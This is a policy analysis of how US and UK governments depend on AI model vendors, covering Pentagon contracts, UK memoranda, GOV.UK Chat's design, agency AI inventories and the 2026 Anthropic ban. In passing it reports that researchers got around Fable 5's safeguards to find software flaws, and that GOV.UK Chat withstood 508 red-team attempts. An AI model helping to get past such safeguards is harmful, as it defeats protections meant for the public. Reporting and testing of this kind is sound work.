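Google's terms are known only from press reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The contract also contains language against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described the deal as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at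 Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google had accepted that it can't veto uses.

OpenAI kept control of its filters, so on paper ChatGPT could block a request on a classified network that Gemini, with its filters loosened, would carry out. The terms for xAI, NVIDIA and Reflection are unpublished, so it is unknown whether those companies kept any similar control. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether he had offered any company terms that he had denied to Anthropic.

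Michael explained the number of deals on television the day they were announced, saying that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the one partner had not wanted to work with the Pentagon in the way the Pentagon wanted. Warren saw the deals as an attempt to put pressure on Anthropic, which was holding out for limits, and cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped they would push the company to drop its reservations. The two explanations are compatible, because a buyer with several suppliers depends less on each of them and so has less need to accept any supplier's conditions.

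Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave DefenseScoop a reason for having several models that has little to do with leverage. People who can ask several models the same question notice where the answers differ, she said, and so learn not to trust any of them too readily. That benefit depends on staff having the models on the same screen, which the agreements alone don't provide.

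### Who supplies what now

In October 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The table below shows the Pentagon's models and vendors since then, as far as officials have described them. The third column lists models that officials have said are in use, and the fourth lists vendors that have only an agreement.

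| Network | Tool | Models in use | Agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive unclassified (Level 5) | GenAI.mil | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | None |
| Classified, inside Maven | Maven Smart System | ChatGPT, Grok | Google, NVIDIA, Reflection |
| Other secret and top secret work (Levels 6 and 7) | Varies | OpenAI's tools in some departments | Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection |
| Special access programs (the most restricted secrets) | None announced | None announced | Expansion planned |

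The Pentagon has the widest choice of models for unclassified office work. Staff drafting a travel order, a policy memo or a supply request can pick from three vendors' models on one portal, and the Pentagon has approved all three for the same kind of data. The exceptions are the agents from the portal's first months, which began on Gemini.

Maven's users can choose between at least two models for targeting and intelligence analysis. Michael said in September that they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He had an incentive to praise the replacements, and Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. However good the two models are, users reach both through one integrator, Palantir. Stanley has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate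 systems, so the older tools may not be available if Palantir's platform fails.

Dependence on one vendor is hardest to judge in classified work outside Maven. In late September, Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to the secret and top secret networks as a future step. People familiar with the military's use of AI said OpenAI's tools had become more common in some departments over the preceding months, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a BBC report. But a department that replaced Claude with ChatGPT and has nothing else approved still relies on one vendor.

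OpenAI's conditions also leave some functions with fewer options than the eight on the list. Equipment that must run a model on board, without a link to the cloud, can't use ChatGPT under the February agreement. The NSA can't use it either without a new agreement. In May the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, despite the ban on the company. If the Pentagon's October statement covers the NSA, the agency has lost Mythos too, and only two of the three most likely replacements for Claude, Gemini and Grok, are open to it without another negotiation.

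## What do the United Kingdom's memoranda with developers lead to?

The British government's best-known agreements with AI developers are the memoranda of understanding that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed in 2025 with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each is a public statement of what the two parties hope to do together. None is a purchase, and unlike GSA's deals and the Pentagon's awards, they gave officials nothing to order. Government teams get their models separately, and some were already using a company's models before it signed.

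### Four memoranda and a free offer

Anthropic signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on February 13, 2025, and the government published it the next day. Its one fairly definite aim is to explore how AI could improve the way people find government information and services online. Anthropic also agreed to continue its research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.

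The agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, followed on June 16. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), Cohere might pilot tools with the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, and with the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools. The company would also give research fellows access to its models and exchange good practice on AI in defense.

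OpenAI's agreement of July 21 was broader. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of advanced models throughout government and business, possibly including justice, defense and education. OpenAI may also join the AI Growth Zones, where the government wants data centers built, and share more technical information with AISI.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on December 11, runs for 36 months. Google will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments and try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. British scientists get priority access to some of Google's research tools, and AISI gets priority access to its frontier models.

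All four memoranda are voluntary, and neither side can enforce them. The Google DeepMind memorandum also rules out any financial commitment, and any advantage or disadvantage for Google in later competitions. The government has since abolished DSIT, so the memoranda matter only as far as the ministers who took over its work want to continue them. In an opinion piece, *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty*, the chief executive Giacomelli (2026) argued that Britain now needs operational control of the AI behind its public services.

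A partnership with Google Cloud, which the government announced in July 2025, was closer to a supply deal. Google offered free training for civil servants and would roll out its services across public institutions, according to Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*. A government source told *The Guardian* that the deal was not put out to tender because no money was changing hands. The government presented the partnership as a way to get rid of "ball and chain" legacy technology, as Bathgate reported in *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. But free services can create a new dependence, much as GSA's dollar offers could.

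### What the government's tools run on

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from official guidance, is the clearest case of a service that followed a memorandum. GDS launched it in the GOV.UK app on May 14, 2026, with a post titled *Answers in seconds, 24/7*. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Users must opt in to the chatbot, so fewer will have tried it.

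The chatbot runs on Anthropic's models. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of the algorithm from October 2025, lists Claude Sonnet 4, which GDS reaches through Amazon's Bedrock service in Ireland. A question goes through several steps:

1. Software rejects any question that contains something like a phone number, an email address or a card number.
2. Claude classifies the question, for instance as a greeting, a request for advice or something that official guidance can answer.
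3. Titan, an Amazon model, converts the question into numbers, so that a search can find passages with a similar meaning among roughly 700,000 from GOV.UK.
4. Claude writes an answer from those passages.
5. A language model checks the answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees it.

GDS therefore designed many of the refusals that users might get. For example, the chatbot rejects a question containing a phone number before sending it to Claude. In two pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate answer, and its safeguards stopped them all, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Most of these rules would stay in place if GDS changed vendors.

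GOV.UK Chat uses one vendor's language model at a time but has already changed vendor once. PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) noted that GDS built it on OpenAI's technology and later moved to Claude. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team plans to evaluate new models and keeps sample questions with ideal answers, which it could use to compare a replacement with Claude.

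If GDS switched models again, it would still have to retest the classifying, writing and checking. If it also replaced Titan, it would have to convert all 700,000 passages again. The official record lists no second language model on standby, so the chatbot would probably stop if Claude became unavailable. The harm would be small, because people could still search GOV.UK and the chatbot makes no decisions about anyone's case.

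The memorandum is hard to separate from the supply of the model here. The record lists the procurement procedure as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", without a price, and Anthropic's staff helped GDS with advice and engineering. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would also help create AI assistants for job seekers. If GDS runs those on Claude as well, a withdrawal by Anthropic could stop two public services at once.

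Civil servants have their own AI tools, several of them in a set named Humphrey. Ed Newton-Rex, a copyright campaigner, used a freedom of information request to find out which models some of these tools ran on. News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* preserves *The Guardian*'s account of the reply. The table combines that account with Bathgate's reporting. Except for the GOV.UK Chat entry, it describes the situation in mid-2025, and the models have probably changed since.

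| Tool | What it does | Model vendor | Can it switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Answers the public's questions | Anthropic | GDS has switched once |
| Consult | Summarizes responses to public consultations | OpenAI | No second vendor named |
| Lex and Parlex | Help to analyze legislative changes | OpenAI | No second vendor named |
| Extract | Digitizes planning documents | Google | No second vendor named |
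| Redbox | Drafts and summarizes documents | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Users chose the model |

Redbox was the only one of these tools that gave its users a fallback, as GenAI.mil now does for Pentagon staff. Consult, Lex and Parlex all depended on OpenAI, so all three would have stopped working if the company had withdrawn.

If each of the six tools counts equally and Redbox is split three ways, OpenAI's share was about 56%, and Google's and Anthropic's were about 22% each. That gives a concentration index of about 0.41, compared with 0.33 for three equal vendors. The calculation is crude, because GOV.UK Chat may have far more users than Lex, but it suggests that the government uses several vendors and leans toward OpenAI.

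The memoranda probably did not produce this variety. Consult, Lex and Parlex were already using OpenAI's models a month before the company signed, and Extract ran on Gemini before Google DeepMind signed. Cohere also signed, but none of the six tools uses its models. Anthropic is the exception, since Kirkwood credits its partnership with getting Claude into the GOV.UK app.

Ordinary office software may matter more than any of these tools. In Northern Ireland, the Department for Infrastructure has given all its staff Copilot Chat and 109 of them the more advanced Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to the written answer to Patsy McGlone's *AQW 45093/22-27* (2026). The department holds no information on individuals' use of AI, so it can't say how much of its work relies on Copilot.

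If a model refuses a task, an official can't turn to a consumer chatbot instead. Ministers, advisers and officials may use only the generative AI tools their own department has approved, according to a June 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*. This protects government data, but staff have no fallback if their department has approved only one tool.

Departments can also run a model themselves, an approach that Lambert (2025), a data scientist at the Department for Business and Trade, discussed in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*. Like the open models in the Pentagon's May agreements, a department's own copy would keep working if the developer withdrew, but it would fall behind newer models.

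### When another government gives the order

American agencies and their vendors answer to the same president, Congress and courts. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, the decision came from their own government. But a British department could lose access to a model because of an order from Washington that British ministers, judges and voters had no say in. The vendor might have to obey the order even if it objected.

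Something close to this happened on June 12, 2026, when the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week with strong safeguards, while only about 50 approved organizations could use Mythos 5, which has fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and its other models were unaffected.

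The United States issued the order for a reason unrelated to Britain. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds also lost access, so buying from a cloud host gave no protection. Using a data center in Ireland would not help either, because the order applied to people based on their nationality.

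Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compared the order with US attempts to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s. Those attempts failed because anyone could copy the software. Frontier models are harder to spread because their developers mostly keep the model files and sell access over the internet, which lets them cut a customer off within hours.

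Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption, at first without success, according to Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a decision made in another country had cut off the world's most advanced AI "for everyone in Britain". This was true, but Americans had also lost access.

The order probably did not stop any British public service. Fable 5 had been available for about three days, and most departments could not have approved it that quickly. GOV.UK Chat would have been unaffected if it was still using Sonnet 4 or another of Anthropic's older models. A government that runs year-old models loses some quality, but it is less exposed to sudden controls on new ones.

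The controls lasted almost three weeks, and the US government eased them for American organizations first. By early July everyone could use Fable 5 again, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations. Canada's cyber security center had received Mythos just over a week before the ban, according to BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*, and Australian security agencies about two weeks before it. The Australian agencies still didn't have access after the controls ended, and the US Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, as Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reported.

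Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. Anthropic could not single out foreigners, so the US government could cut them off only by cutting off Americans too. That is a real deterrent for a mass-market product but a weak one for government contracts, because a vendor knows which of its customers are British departments. Martin also warned that Washington could use access as leverage.

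Having several vendors helps little if one government can give orders to all of them. The US government told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners days before it lifted the controls on Anthropic, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. All the vendors in the table are American, so the concentration index for the six tools is 1 when measured by home government instead of by company.

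AISI is the British public body that clearly lost early access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving the institute early access, the first time it had done so with one of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to the model.

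Later that month, the White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The UK's good relations with a second developer did not help once the same request went to both.

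In October the White House restored the UK's access to new AI models for safety tests after Narayan lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. AISI was by then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan was confident that the access would continue, but said that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" must be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is. No public service depended on this access, though the institute helped GDS look for weaknesses in GOV.UK Chat, and it can warn departments about new models only if it can test them.

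The government has the same exposure to the companies that host its cloud services. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said Amazon and Microsoft provide as much as 80% of the cloud services the government buys, and that officials don't know the exact level of dependence. The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) also reported a £473 million, ten-year contract under which Amazon will manage British tax data.

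Onwurah described the US Cloud Act as a legal "kill switch". That law mainly makes American companies hand over data, so the June directive is a better precedent for a shutdown. No cloud service that the British government uses has yet been shut down this way. Losing one could do far more damage than losing a model, because GOV.UK Chat's database, its software and Claude all run on Amazon's cloud.

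### Critics and the government's answer

Complaints about dependence began well before the June order. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove called the OpenAI memorandum evidence of a "credulous approach" to big technology companies. Kirkwood thought it odd to describe a partnership with an American company as a step toward "sovereign AI". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who signed the Anthropic memorandum, answered such criticism by saying that meeting technology companies was his job and promising British firms a fair chance at contracts.

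Other critics worry more about influence than shutdowns. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reported that an act of Parliament already contains text written by a language model. The advice ministers receive from models could reflect the politics of the people who control those models, and a department might not notice, whereas it would certainly notice a refusal. Dunn raised this concern with a very senior figure in the government's AI work, who took it seriously.

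After the June order, Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not directly address national security. Lloyd said Britain should become strong in parts of the industry that other countries would be worse off without. This might make Washington more reluctant to cut Britain off, but it would not keep a department's tools running if Washington did so anyway.

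The government is spending £1.1 billion on computing equipment and has a £500 million Sovereign AI fund for domestic developers. The fund is only slightly larger than Amazon's contract for tax data. Fakti, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that ministers ordered an urgent assessment of the economic damage if Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models became unavailable. A government source said that even a few weeks without them would hurt the economy.

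There is a reasonable case for accepting the dependence. American companies make the strongest models, and avoiding them would worsen public services now to guard against a cutoff that might never come. The June order lasted less than three weeks and covered two new models. Gartner analyst Mary Mesaglio advised organizations to design systems that can change models, which costs less than building a national champion. A British department, though, would need at least one model beyond the reach of a US order, such as an open model run on its own computers or one from a developer outside the United States.

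## Do agencies in practice run one vendor's model or several?

US civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists into one inventory. The 2025 edition is the best public evidence of which vendors' models agencies run, as distinct from which ones they may buy. Several vendors appear in it, but most entries don't identify a model, so it is hard to tell what any one office depends on. In Britain, a campaigner needed a freedom of information request to find out which models some of the government's tools ran on.

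### What 3,611 uses can't show

The inventory lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Of these, 102 (about 2.8%) name a version of Microsoft Copilot and 25 (about 0.7%) name Claude. Most of the Claude entries come from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

Neither percentage is a market share, because much of the inventory has nothing to do with frontier models. The Department of Labor's *SI Use Case Inventory*, for example, includes software that assigns occupation codes to job titles and software that fills in missing survey answers. The inventory also counts planned and discontinued uses. Agencies had deployed only 1,040 of the 3,611 uses, while 1,479 had not reached a pilot and 314 had ended, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a summary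 of OMB's data. Comparing the two products only with each other would be just as misleading, because Copilot would appear to have 80% of the market and ChatGPT, which several agencies have given to their staff, would appear to have none.

Each entry also counts as one use, however many people rely on it. A ChatGPT pilot in HHS's Office for Civil Rights is one use. Meanwhile, OMB official Eric Ueland said in the spring of 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

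Those big chatbots have the most users but barely affect the total. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify uses of off-the-shelf software in a consolidated summary, because reporting every use individually was impractical. Some agencies published their summaries, which often contain more information about chatbots than the main inventory does.

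The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report to the inventory, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. The inventory therefore omits the Pentagon's classified work, which relied on Claude alone until 2026, and its unclassified portal, which has about 1.7 million users. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), it also omits AI projects run through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that began in 2025. Brookings counted 41 agencies in the data, while Government Executive counted 56. The difference may be agencies that reported only commercial products.

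The inventory has a field for the vendor's name, but agencies mostly left it blank, even for their most consequential uses. OMB calls a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Agencies filled in the vendor field for 115 of 445 such uses, or 26%, according to AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*. Some of those 115 entries don't identify a vendor. The FBI entered "AI Service Provider" four times, and an Energy Department laboratory entered Python, a programming language.

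Law enforcement accounts for 74 of the 115 entries, many of them for tools such as license-plate readers and face recognition. The Justice Department filled in the field for 57 of its 114 high-impact uses but named a vendor of frontier models for only one. That vendor is OpenAI, for a pilot chatbot at the Drug Enforcement Administration that answers employees' questions about policy.

### Four agencies up close

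HHS is the clearest case of a department with several vendors, with models from all four frontier companies. It gave its staff ChatGPT and then, in December 2025, Claude. Deputy Secretary O'Neill told them to use either or to "ask both and compare the responses", according to FEDmanager's *HHS Launches Sweeping AI Strategy as FDA Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools*. Google's Gemini was also available. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reported that the department's lists of AI uses include an OpenAI research tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a government version of xAI's Grok for first drafts and social media posts.

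The same department had at least one important tool that ran on a single vendor's model. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, launched an assistant called Elsa to speed up its reviews of new products. The agency originally built Elsa on Claude, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*, and began moving it to Gemini in 2026. An FDA reviewer could use ChatGPT separately, but that would not give Elsa a second model.

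The Department of Labor also seems to use several vendors' models, though the evidence is weaker. The table of 28 individual uses on its website lists no vendors, and AI Analytics' register adds only Amazon, for software that removes personal information from text. The department's separate list of 14 commercial uses mentions ChatGPT three times and Gemini and Claude twice each. The entry for drafting documents is "ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude", and the one for planning a journey is "Google Maps, Apple Maps". The department may use all of these products, or it may have listed them as examples of the kind of product it uses.

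According to an earlier FedScoop report, staff using the Labor Department's own AI platform could choose between two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI and both provided through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The platform suggested several uses for them, including a translator, a memo writer and a "pros and cons analyzer". A refusal by OpenAI could have affected all of these, even though employees might have thought of them as separate tools.

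The Social Security Administration listed only one frontier vendor for its high-impact uses, "Microsoft / OpenAI". This probably means an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud. The agency listed nine such uses and gave vendors for four. Two of the four list Microsoft / OpenAI: a policy assistant, still a pilot, and a deployed tool that helps with vocational assessments in disability cases. The other two are an identity-checking service and an IBM system that helps pick out disability claims for quick decisions. The agency reported 33 uses in all, so it may use other vendors elsewhere.

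The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a small agency that investigates trade disputes, relies almost entirely on one vendor for AI. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists 11 tasks, and Microsoft 365 Copilot does nine of them, from sorting email to writing code. The other two are news monitoring and travel booking. Each task has between 1 and 100 licenses, so this dependence affects few people.

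### Models inside software an agency already has

Most of the 102 entries for Microsoft's Copilot almost certainly refer to a product running on OpenAI's models, because government versions of Copilot had no Claude option until August 2026, after agencies had submitted their 2025 inventories. Some of the entries may refer to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that Microsoft sells separately. An agency with both Copilot and ChatGPT had two contracts, but both products probably ran on OpenAI's models. The 2025 inventory doesn't show whether any agency has turned on Claude in Copilot since August.

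An agency often gets its first AI model from the company that already supplies its office software. The trade commission uses Microsoft's, so its staff got Copilot. GSA uses Google Workspace and reported Gemini in it as a deployed tool, although the agency also runs its own chatbot and offers several vendors' models to other agencies through USAi. Both arrangements are reasonable, because it is convenient to use a model that can already open the agency's documents. But the choice may have depended more on a decision about email several years earlier than on any comparison of models.

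Integrators make the model vendor harder to identify. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Palantir tool named ELITE to extract information from rap sheets and warrants with generative AI, according to FedScoop's report on the Homeland Security inventory. Palantir's systems can run more than one vendor's models, so the integrator's name doesn't show whose model ELITE uses. HHS listed Palantir for more than 15 uses.

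The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, seems to have used one model at a time, so employees had no second model within the tool if the first declined their request. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), citing an internal document, reported that StateChat was running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by February 2026 and that the department then replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In June 2025, Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff* (2025) had described StateChat as an in-house tool that works with technology from Palantir and Microsoft, so a count of suppliers based on that description would have missed both Anthropic and OpenAI.

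Separate tools can also run on the same cloud. Labor reached its OpenAI models through Azure, Social Security's entries name Microsoft beside OpenAI, and ICE developed a real-time translation service with Azure, according to another FedScoop report. The public record shows no AI contract common to all three agencies, but a prolonged Azure failure could interrupt work at each of them, even if ICE's translator uses no OpenAI model.

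### One department measured at two layers

The value of the concentration index, the sum of squared shares, depends on which layer a person measures. Take an invented department that does its AI work with four tools:

| Tool | Seller | Share of AI work | Model vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and email | Microsoft | 35% | OpenAI |
| Fraud cases | Palantir | 25% | OpenAI |
| Staff chatbot | Built in-house | 20% | OpenAI |
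| Legal research | A legal publisher | 20% | OpenAI |

The index by seller, counting the in-house team as a seller, is 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.20², or about 0.27. Four equal sellers would give 0.25, so the department looks about as diverse as it could be with four sellers. But OpenAI has 100% of the work when measured by model vendor, so that index is 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it, which here is 3.8 sellers and one model vendor.

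Now suppose the legal publisher switches to Claude and Palantir switches the fraud system to Gemini. OpenAI keeps 55% of the work, Gemini has 25% and Claude has 20%. The index for model vendors falls from 1 to 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.20², or about 0.41. If OpenAI's model began refusing requests, 45% of the department's work would carry on as before, which is an improvement. But each office still has only one model, so its own index is still 1. The fraud team now risks refusals from Google's model instead of OpenAI's.

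The same calculation can be done with less confidence from Labor's published lists. They mention ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude seven times among its commercial tools, which gives an index of (3/7)² + (2/7)² + (2/7)², or 0.35, close to the 0.33 of three equal vendors. The index was 1 for the AI platform that FedScoop described. Mentions are a poor measure of use, and the two figures describe different times. An accurate calculation would need each tool's share of the work and the model behind it. OMB's summaries collect rough license numbers, and the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* has a separate spreadsheet for them, though some licenses go unused.

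### A purchase that only Anthropic could win

HHS had the most varied set of chatbots of any civilian department whose lists have drawn attention, but on October 19, 2026, it announced that it planned to buy Claude from Anthropic without a competition, known as a sole-source award. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* quotes the reason given in the notice: "The capability is specific to one provider". The department argued that Claude belongs to Anthropic and that it needed to continue the Claude service it already had. It listed chat, drafting, summarization, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls as the functions that only Claude could provide.

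A spokesperson later said this would be a six-month "bridge" contract to keep the service running after Anthropic's $1 offer ended on October 31. HHS planned to use the six months to arrange a longer-term agreement with several vendors, chosen by competition, under which its offices could place orders.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about lock-in, read the notice as an admission that HHS depends on Claude. She also thought its reasoning was circular, since only Anthropic can provide Claude. The listed functions are ordinary chatbot functions that ChatGPT and Gemini also perform. She said the department could have planned for the change because the end date was public and the offer had already run a month longer than first agreed.

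David Timm, a government contracts lawyer, pointed out in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* that HHS had already switched Claude off earlier in the year, when President Trump banned it, and had been "able to muddle through", presumably with other models. That weakens the claim that HHS needed Claude for continuity. Timm thought a rival's protest would have some basis, but doubted that OpenAI or Google would file one, because both might already be selling to the department.

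The purchase was probably small. HHS used a purchasing rule for contracts under $350,000, which is less than about $58,000 a month over six months. Staff across the department had been able to use Claude since December, except during the months of the ban. If HHS applied the rule correctly, it either expected fairly light use or meant to limit it. Timm wasn't sure the rule was the right one, because the notice gave no price.

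The department's decision was partly defensible. Six months is short, and ending the service on October 31 would have interrupted whatever its staff had built around Claude when a competition was already on the way. GSA's new agreement with Anthropic didn't arrive until October 27, as Wilkinson reported, so officials writing the notice may not have known that a 40% discount was coming. But the notice is better evidence that losing Claude would have been inconvenient than that HHS had a technical need for it. HHS had other approved chatbots and had recently worked without Claude, so it had a fallback for ordinary drafting and summarizing. The notice doesn't show whether it also had one for data-analysis workflows and connected applications, which take more work to move.

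### Which agencies have one vendor and which have several

The table classifies nine agencies based on disclosures by the agencies or by reporters who obtained their documents. A workflow means one tool or one recurring task. Copilot counts as OpenAI where its use predates the option to choose Claude.

| Agency | Model vendors named | Across the agency | Within a workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Several | Several for staff chat, one for Elsa |
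| Energy | OpenAI, Anthropic | Several, in different laboratories | Mostly unknown |
| Homeland Security | Anthropic and others | Several | Several for some document work, unknown for ELITE |
| Labor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Probably several | One on the staff platform |
| State | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Unknown beyond StateChat | One in StateChat |
| Social Security | OpenAI | One among the high-impact entries | One in each of two disability tools |
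| Trade Commission | OpenAI, through Copilot | One | One |
| Justice | OpenAI, in one pilot | Unknown | Unknown |
| Veterans Affairs | Almost none | Unknown | Unknown |

The government as a whole uses several vendors. Where the public can tell which model a workflow uses, the workflow usually relies on one vendor, but that pattern is based on a handful of tools, and reporters may have looked hardest at the ones that caused trouble. Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, is an exception. Anthropic was one of several vendors behind the agency's tools for summarizing documents and generating text, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. It is unclear whether an officer there could switch between vendors or whether each vendor handled a separate part of the work.

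The Department of Energy uses a variety of models because its laboratories choose separately. Oak Ridge National Laboratory listed Copilot and an OpenAI project among its high-impact uses, and Idaho National Laboratory was piloting Claude for coding. Idaho also reported three chatbots for nuclear reactor work, named MauroGPT, LotusAI and RickoverAI, and gave "open source development" as the vendor. If these run on open models that the laboratory hosts itself, no vendor can withdraw them. Separate choices make the department less likely to lose all its models at once, though a refusal could still stop one laboratory's work.

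The Department of Veterans Affairs has the largest gaps. It reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half of the government's total, and named a vendor for at most two of them. Its list includes a tool that summarizes clinical data and a voicebot for its call centers. If a vendor's model began declining questions about medication, the published entries would give readers almost no way to tell which of these tools, if any, would be affected.

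## What happened when one vendor was cut off across the US government?

On February 27, 2026, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Agencies' published inventories seldom show which tools depend on which vendor's model. An agency that has to remove one vendor's models must find out which of its tools use them, and the time it needs to remove them is a fair measure of how replaceable the vendor was.

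The president's post gave agencies "like" the Pentagon that were using Claude "at various levels" six months to stop using it. This could have meant the Pentagon alone or any agency with Claude in its systems. NASA read it as including other agencies, but most civilian agencies stopped without waiting. A little over an hour after the post, Pete Hegseth wrote that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic either. The dispute was over two military and surveillance uses, but the ban covered every use, including coding and summarizing.

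### The first week

In its August ruling for Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used the agencies' internal messages to establish what each agency did. The table adds officials' accounts of the effects, mostly from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

| Agency | What it did | When | Known effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended Claude on USAi and dropped Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule | February 27 | USAi still had other vendors' models |
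| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked Claude | February 27 | None, according to the agency |
| State | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic | From February 27 | StateChat moved to an OpenAI model |
| Health and Human Services | Disabled Claude but kept users' history | From February 27 | Staff still had ChatGPT |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model | February 28 | A proposed use never began |
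| NASA | Ended at least some access | Around February 28 | Two chatbots had no clear replacement |
| Treasury | Removed Claude from its systems | March 2 to 6 | About 100 engineers changed coding tools |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI | Early March | Projects stopped |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude for Government | March 3 | Unknown |
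| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools | Early March | Unknown |
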